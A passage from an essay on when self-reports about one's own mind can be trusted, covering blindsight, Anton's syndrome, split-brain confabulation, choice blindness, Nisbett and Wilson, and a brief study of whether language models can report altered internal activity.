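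Block's discussion shows why it may be impossible to isolate any extra resources that experience uses. Experience could be how information reaches the systems that reason and control action. An unconscious brain would then need another way to deliver that information, which might use just as many resources. Experience could also be identical to that use of information, in which case removing one would remove the other. Or it could be a by-product with no effects, a view called epiphenomenalism, which Block rejects in *Evidence against epiphenomenalism*.

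If experience has no effects, it cannot distract or slow anyone down. At most, the processes that produce it might waste energy. Sarasti's claim that pain distracts people can therefore be true only if pain influences behaviour, and something that influences behaviour can help as well as harm. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly without noticing. Their injuries show that the pain system is useful, but not that the feeling is, because these people usually lack the warning signals too.

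The balance may also differ between species. Humphrey thinks that octopuses have little interest in themselves or others, so sensation would be wasted on them and genes for it would soon disappear. An intelligent alien with a similar way of life might do well without sensation, though a social mammal might not.

Patients with blindsight cannot serve as a model for a creature with no consciousness. They grew up with V1, or lost it in childhood after years of normal sight, so the rest of the brain developed to work with it. They also consciously understand the question, remember what an X looks like and agree to guess. Their successes therefore do not show what a mind could achieve with no consciousness at all, and their failures do not show that such a mind would fail, because it would have evolved to use unconscious information from the start, while the patients rely on what an injury left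 intact.

It is no safer to draw conclusions about frogs from Helen. Humphrey compares film of Helen reaching for peanuts with film of a bullfrog catching ants, and argues that because Helen had no visual experience, the frog has none either. But a frog's midbrain gets most of its visual signals straight from the eyes, whereas Katz and colleagues found that a monkey's normally depends on V1. A damaged monkey brain is therefore not equivalent to a frog's, and the frog might have visual experience even if Helen had none.

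## What these splits show about reports of one's own mind

Researchers learn what patients experience in the blind field mainly from what the patients say. Phillips gives more weight to their descriptions of faint sensations than to their denials of seeing, while Michel and Lau are readier to accept the denials. Research on self-report, including studies of people with normal sight, gives some idea of when to believe each kind of statement.

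Before a person can report a stimulus or a decision, information about it has to reach the parts of the brain that control speech or a deliberate key press. The person then judges whether there is anything to report, and puts it into words or picks one of the available answers. Any of these steps can fail, even when the person is being honest.

### Missing signals, strict judgements and baseless reports

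On the standard view of type 1 blindsight, information from the blind field can guide a hand movement or a guess but never reaches the systems that produce the report. On this view, a patient who says "I saw nothing" is right about the experience, even though the brain has processed the light. Memory can split in a similar way. The patient H.M. could form almost no new conscious memories after a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes. *A little history goes a long way* recounts that he and similar patients could still learn to draw objects while viewing them in a mirror, but could not remember having learned.

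On the criterion view, the information does arrive, but the patient judges it too weak or too odd to mention. Changing the question can then change the answer, as it did when experimenters asked G.Y. whether he was aware of a light instead of whether he saw it. The wording alone can also make a report fail, since a patient who feels a vibration when a picture appears may honestly answer no to "Did you see it?"

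A person can also give a report without a suitable signal to base it on. Confabulation is a sincere but false account of one's own perception or reasons.

These failures need different remedies. Encouraging people to mention even the vaguest sensation should help if they are too cautious, but it cannot restore a missing signal. In people who tend to confabulate, it may produce more false reports.

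### Blind people who say they can see

People with Anton's syndrome, which Keeton reads about in Watts's novel, are blind but deny it. Their denial is an example of a report made without a suitable signal. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman whose strokes had damaged both occipital lobes. She walked into objects, denied any loss of sight and gave false descriptions of her surroundings.

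According to *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke*, such patients' pupils may still respond to light because the damage spares the pathways for this reflex. A doctor who heard the patient claim to see and shone a torch into each eye might therefore find two apparent signs of normal sight in a blind person.

Severe loss of sight does not always lead to denial. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* describes a 57-year-old man whose earlier strokes had left him able to perceive only light. He did not deny that loss, but he developed Anton's syndrome after new strokes five years later. Something besides his sight had probably changed. Nobody knows what causes the denial, though *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* favours damage to the white matter of the parietal lobe as the explanation. Such damage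 might disconnect the visual areas from regions that would normally detect their failure.

Some patients with Anton's syndrome may be describing a real experience. In 1995, Georg Goldenberg and colleagues described a woman who was blind from damage to V1 but could still form visual images in her mind, and they suggested she mistook these images for sight. If so, she did have visual experiences but wrongly thought they came from her eyes. The syndrome is therefore strong evidence that people can be wrong about whether they can see, but weaker evidence that they can be wrong about what they are experiencing.

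### The speaking half of a split brain

People can also be wrong about why they did something. Some of the best-known examples come from patients whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum to control severe epilepsy. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech. A word shown briefly in the left visual field goes to the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand but usually cannot speak.

In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient known as P.S., whose right hemisphere could read. In his left visual field, they flashed an instruction to stand up, and he stood. When they asked why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch."

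Another test used two pictures at once, a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. P.S. then chose related pictures from a set, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel matched the snow, but he explained that you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

P.S. could also answer questions by picking out Scrabble letters with his left hand. When the experimenters showed a question about his ideal job on the left side of his view, he spelled "race car driver" with that hand. When they asked him aloud, he said "draftsman". Speech was evidently not his only way of answering questions about himself, and his spoken answers were not obviously better.

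The researchers explained P.S.'s invented reasons with Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find it stressful when events do not match their expectations. On their account, P.S. relieved this stress by finding a reason for what his body had done. A simpler explanation may be enough. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in 1972 that people often work out their own attitudes by observing their behaviour, much as a stranger would. P.S. found himself standing and someone asked why. A need to stretch was a reasonable guess, but he was wrong to present it as something he knew.

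### How divided are split-brain patients?

This interpretation assumes that the instruction never reached the side of the brain that spoke. Yair Pinto and colleagues questioned the textbook view behind that assumption in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017). They tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery. Neither could compare a picture on the left with one on the right, but both knew when something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and they recognised its position, orientation and identity well above chance. They did equally well answering with the left hand, the right hand or in words, even on trials where they felt highly confident. Pinto's team concluded that the operation divides visual perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

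In *Unifying control over the body*, Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) replied that the two hemispheres might have other ways to share information. Signals could cross below the cortex, and each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side. After many years, patients might also have learned to use tiny movements of the eyes or face as cues. An earlier patient, L.B., could name any digit from 2 to 9 that appeared on the left. He said that he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out", which is believable because he took steadily longer to name larger digits, as counting would predict. Pinto's team had not reported response times for spoken answers, which might have revealed a similar strategy.

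In the joint review *Split-Brain* (2020), de Haan, Corballis, Pinto, Volz and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient to say whether these patients have one consciousness or two. They also pointed out that patients can accurately say that something appeared on the left, and where. Patients who told earlier researchers that they saw "nothing" there may have meant that they could not identify or name what appeared. In *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), Pinto, Villa and colleagues still argue that conscious processes stay unified while automatic ones are split.

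Newer patients fit the older account better. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three people with complete cuts, and all three showed the classic difficulties. One of them, T.J., insisted that she felt nothing when the experimenters put an object in her left hand. Yet when they touched one of her fingers, she could point to the spot with the thumb of the same hand, and she did so correctly in all 26 trials across her two hands. When she had to show the matching spot on the other hand, she was right in only 4 of 30 trials, fewer than guessing would normally give.

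T.J. also blamed her eyesight when her right hand could not arrange four blocks into a square. She then copied most of the patterns easily with her left hand, which suggests that her eyesight was not the problem. Her explanation looks much like the reasons P.S. invented, but it is one remark from a session with only two right-hand trials. A frustrated patient might well have guessed that she was not seeing properly.

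P.S.'s explanations were false either way, but where the process failed depends on how the dispute is resolved. If the hemispheres have separate streams of awareness, the instruction never reached the one that spoke. If P.S. was a single perceiver, he may have been aware of the instruction in some way but unable to put it into words.

### Choice blindness

P.S. had lost a connection that other people have, so his mistakes do not show that healthy people invent their reasons. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested this in people without brain damage. They showed 120 volunteers pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card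 trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

The volunteers noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including people who later said they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26%. Many volunteers then explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen was not wearing any. Among the people who noticed nothing, 84% said afterwards that they would have spotted such a swap.

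According to BPS Research Digest, the volunteers' explanations for swapped photographs were as emotional, detailed and confident as those for real choices. Petter Johansson said interviews with the volunteers confirmed that they had not simply been afraid to mention the swap.

The effect extends beyond faces to tastes and smells. In 2010, the same group asked supermarket shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly gave them the rejected one to taste or smell again. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

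These experiments show that people can sincerely give a reason that played no part in their choice, but not that they always do. An explanation may be true even if it sounds like an invented one, though a listener evidently cannot rely on confidence or detail to tell the two apart. The choices were also unimportant, and people had no reason to suspect that anyone would swap the photographs. Someone who has thought hard about whether to move abroad may remember their reasons much better.

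### Nisbett and Wilson on reasons

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented choice blindness as a way to continue research that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had made famous in 1977. The paper called that work's legacy "mixed" because researchers cited it constantly but had no programme of experiments to extend it.

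In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings on a table and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They said they had chosen on quality. Nobody mentioned position, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

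In another experiment, volunteers memorised pairs of words. Those whose list included "ocean" and "moon" were about twice as likely to answer "Tide" when the experimenter later asked them to name a detergent. They said they named it because it was the best-known brand, or because they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people cannot observe the processes behind their judgements and, when asked for a reason, rely on common ideas about what would make a person act that way. In support, they found that outsiders who only read a description of an experiment predicted much the same influences that participants reported.

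Nisbett and Wilson limited this conclusion, accepting that people know a great deal about what they are sensing, feeling and paying attention to. When a blindsight patient says "I saw nothing", the patient is describing what they perceived, whereas "I was only guessing" describes how they arrived at an answer. The patient could be right to deny seeing a light and still be wrong to call the answer a pure guess.

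### What the critics left standing

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that some of these experiments had asked people for something they could not know. The researchers found each effect by comparing many people, but each volunteer had only one choice to judge from. A shopper who picks the stockings on the right cannot tell from that choice alone that being on the right made them more likely to be picked.

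Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that position may not have been the direct cause of the shoppers' choices. Suppose shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last. Most would choose a pair on the right without preferring that side. They could then correctly deny that position had influenced them, because the experimenters had asked about the wrong cause.

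Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can give useful reports if they say what they are thinking while they work on a problem, because they only have to express information they are already using. People who are asked afterwards why they did something have to remember what happened and may fill the gaps by inference.

These objections undermine the claim that people have no access to their reasons, but not the more modest claim that people often confidently give a reason they lack the information to know. The volunteer who praised the earrings is a clear example, because that reason would be wrong on any account of the choice.

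### Schwitzgebel on current experience

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts even the reports that Nisbett and Wilson trusted. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), he argues that people make large mistakes about their own current experience, even when they attend to it carefully.

Many people believe that they see a wide area clearly at any one moment. They can test this by looking straight ahead while slowly moving a playing card from the edge of their view towards the centre. The card has to come surprisingly close to the centre before they can identify it. Schwitzgebel also asks readers to picture the front of their house and say how much of the image is detailed at once, or whether it has colour throughout. Many are unsure, although the image is supposedly in their own mind.

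Schwitzgebel has also collected reports about dreams. In surveys from the 1940s and 1950s, most Americans said they rarely dreamed in colour, whereas later generations mostly said they did. He doubts that the dreams changed so much and suspects that people described them by comparison with the films of their time.

Some of these cases are not mistakes about a current experience. Reports of dreams depend on memory, and people who misjudge how much they see clearly may hold a false general belief that they correct once they try the card test. Schwitzgebel accepts that people seldom go wrong about severe pain or a large patch of bright colour in front of them, but he argues that researchers should not judge introspection by its easiest cases.

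The blind field is probably one of the hardest things to report on. Any sensations there are faint and unfamiliar, and people have no common words for them. This gives some support to Phillips's doubts about patients' denials, but it is also a reason for caution about the descriptions he relies on, such as G.Y.'s black shadow on a black background.

### Training and better questions

People can become better at describing their experience if someone can tell them when they are wrong. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Titchener trained students with pairs of musical tones. When two loud tones sound together, listeners can often hear a faint third tone whose frequency is the difference between the two. Tones of 1,000 and 1,200 hertz can produce one of 200 hertz. The teacher could calculate what the student should hear and correct a false report. Schwitzgebel has cautiously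 defended this kind of training.

Most experiences do not allow such a calculation. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt tries to improve reports by asking about single moments. His volunteers carry a beeper that sounds at random and note what they were experiencing just before each beep. He then interviews them in detail, usually within a day. In a 2008 study with Christopher Heavey, 30 students reported inner speech in about a quarter of their samples on average, but individual figures ranged from none to three-quarters. Asking about one moment gives people less reason to fall back on a general theory of how they think, but the researcher still has no independent way to check their answers.

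In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the choice blindness experiment with photographs, but after some choices an interviewer helped the volunteer recall in detail how they had chosen. Volunteers who had this help detected 80% of the swaps, far more than in the original experiment. Careful questioning evidently helped people remember what they had chosen. It is less clear whether they also learned the true causes of their choice, because someone who remembers a face well can notice a swap without knowing why they found the face attractive.

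Questions can also create false reports. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car accident, then asked some how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other and others how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. A week later, 32% of the "smashed" group remembered broken glass, compared with 14% of the "hit" group, though the film showed none. An interviewer who keeps asking a patient about faint sensations in the blind field similarly risks creating false reports.

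### When a report deserves trust

A report is more trustworthy if it changes when the state it describes changes. A woman with Anton's syndrome who says "I can see" whether or not anything is in front of her provides no information about her sight. Similarly, a patient who reports a sensation on every trial may be trying to please the experimenter. The simplest way to check is to include trials with no stimulus.

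Researchers can also compare the report with behaviour or with activity in the body. T.J.'s accurate pointing showed that her left hand had not lost its sense of touch, and L.B.'s response times supported his account of counting. But the comparison has to involve the process the report describes. For example, a healthy pupil reflex is little evidence of whether someone with damage to V1 can see.

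No comparison gives researchers direct access to a patient's experience. They trust eye responses as a sign of awareness largely because those responses accompany reports of awareness in people with healthy vision. An unusual eye response can therefore give them reason to doubt a patient's denial of awareness, but it can't prove the denial wrong in the way that measuring a table can prove someone's estimate of its width wrong.

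The reliability of a report also depends on the question, which should not suggest an answer and should leave room for "I don't know" and for experiences the researcher hasn't thought of. "Why did you do that?" is risky because it assumes the person knows the reason, and almost anyone can think of a plausible one. Asking what a person noticed a moment ago is usually safer, as long as a real observation would sound different from a plausible guess.

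### Language models with a known internal state

In experiments on people, researchers can swap a photograph, but they cannot set a particular internal state and then ask about it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) did this with eight language models, drawing on human research on confabulation and swapped choices. Ferrara altered a model's internal activity on some runs but not others, then asked whether anything had changed. None of the models answered better than chance. Yet in two of them, a simple program that read the internal activity distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%.

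The information existed but did not reach the answer, much as in the standard view of type 1 blindsight. A specially trained model could report it, correctly identifying all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. One of the eight untrained models always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its confidence in that answer tended to be lower after an alteration. These models were small, and Ferrara cites earlier work in which a larger one sometimes detected this kind of change. The experiment measures whether information reaches a report and does not address whether language models have experiences.

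### Three claims by one patient

P4, the stroke patient who at first pressed no keys for targets in his blind field, made several claims about his own mind, some more trustworthy than others. According to *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, he was 63 and had lost the upper right quarter of his visual field about ten months earlier. He said he had no vision there but sometimes had feelings of movement or vibration, which he thought came at random.

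His claim to have the feelings is believable because his key presses matched the targets once the researchers asked about the feelings. The request to press might have encouraged him to press more often, but he could not have learned from it when a target was there. A man guessing what the researchers hoped to hear would also be unlikely to give the description he gave.

His belief that the feelings were random was a claim about their cause, and it was wrong. He had no good way to know the cause, because he could not see the images that produced the feelings, and nothing in the feelings themselves indicated where they came from. He was in much the same position as P.S., who knew that he was standing but not that somebody had told him to.

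His statement that he had no vision there is harder to judge. His eye responses and his modest success at judging the targets' orientation show that his brain was processing visual information, but not that the experience felt like seeing. His success with orientation is also puzzling, because a vibration has no obvious tilt. Either he experienced more than he managed to describe, or some of the information guided his answers without being part of his experience.

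The researchers could investigate this by asking P4 to choose an orientation for every target, including the 46% that he did not report sensing. If he did better than chance on those as well, he would have information that his reports of sensation had missed. He might still have had a feeling too faint to report, so they would also need to include trials with no target and let him grade his experience after each choice.
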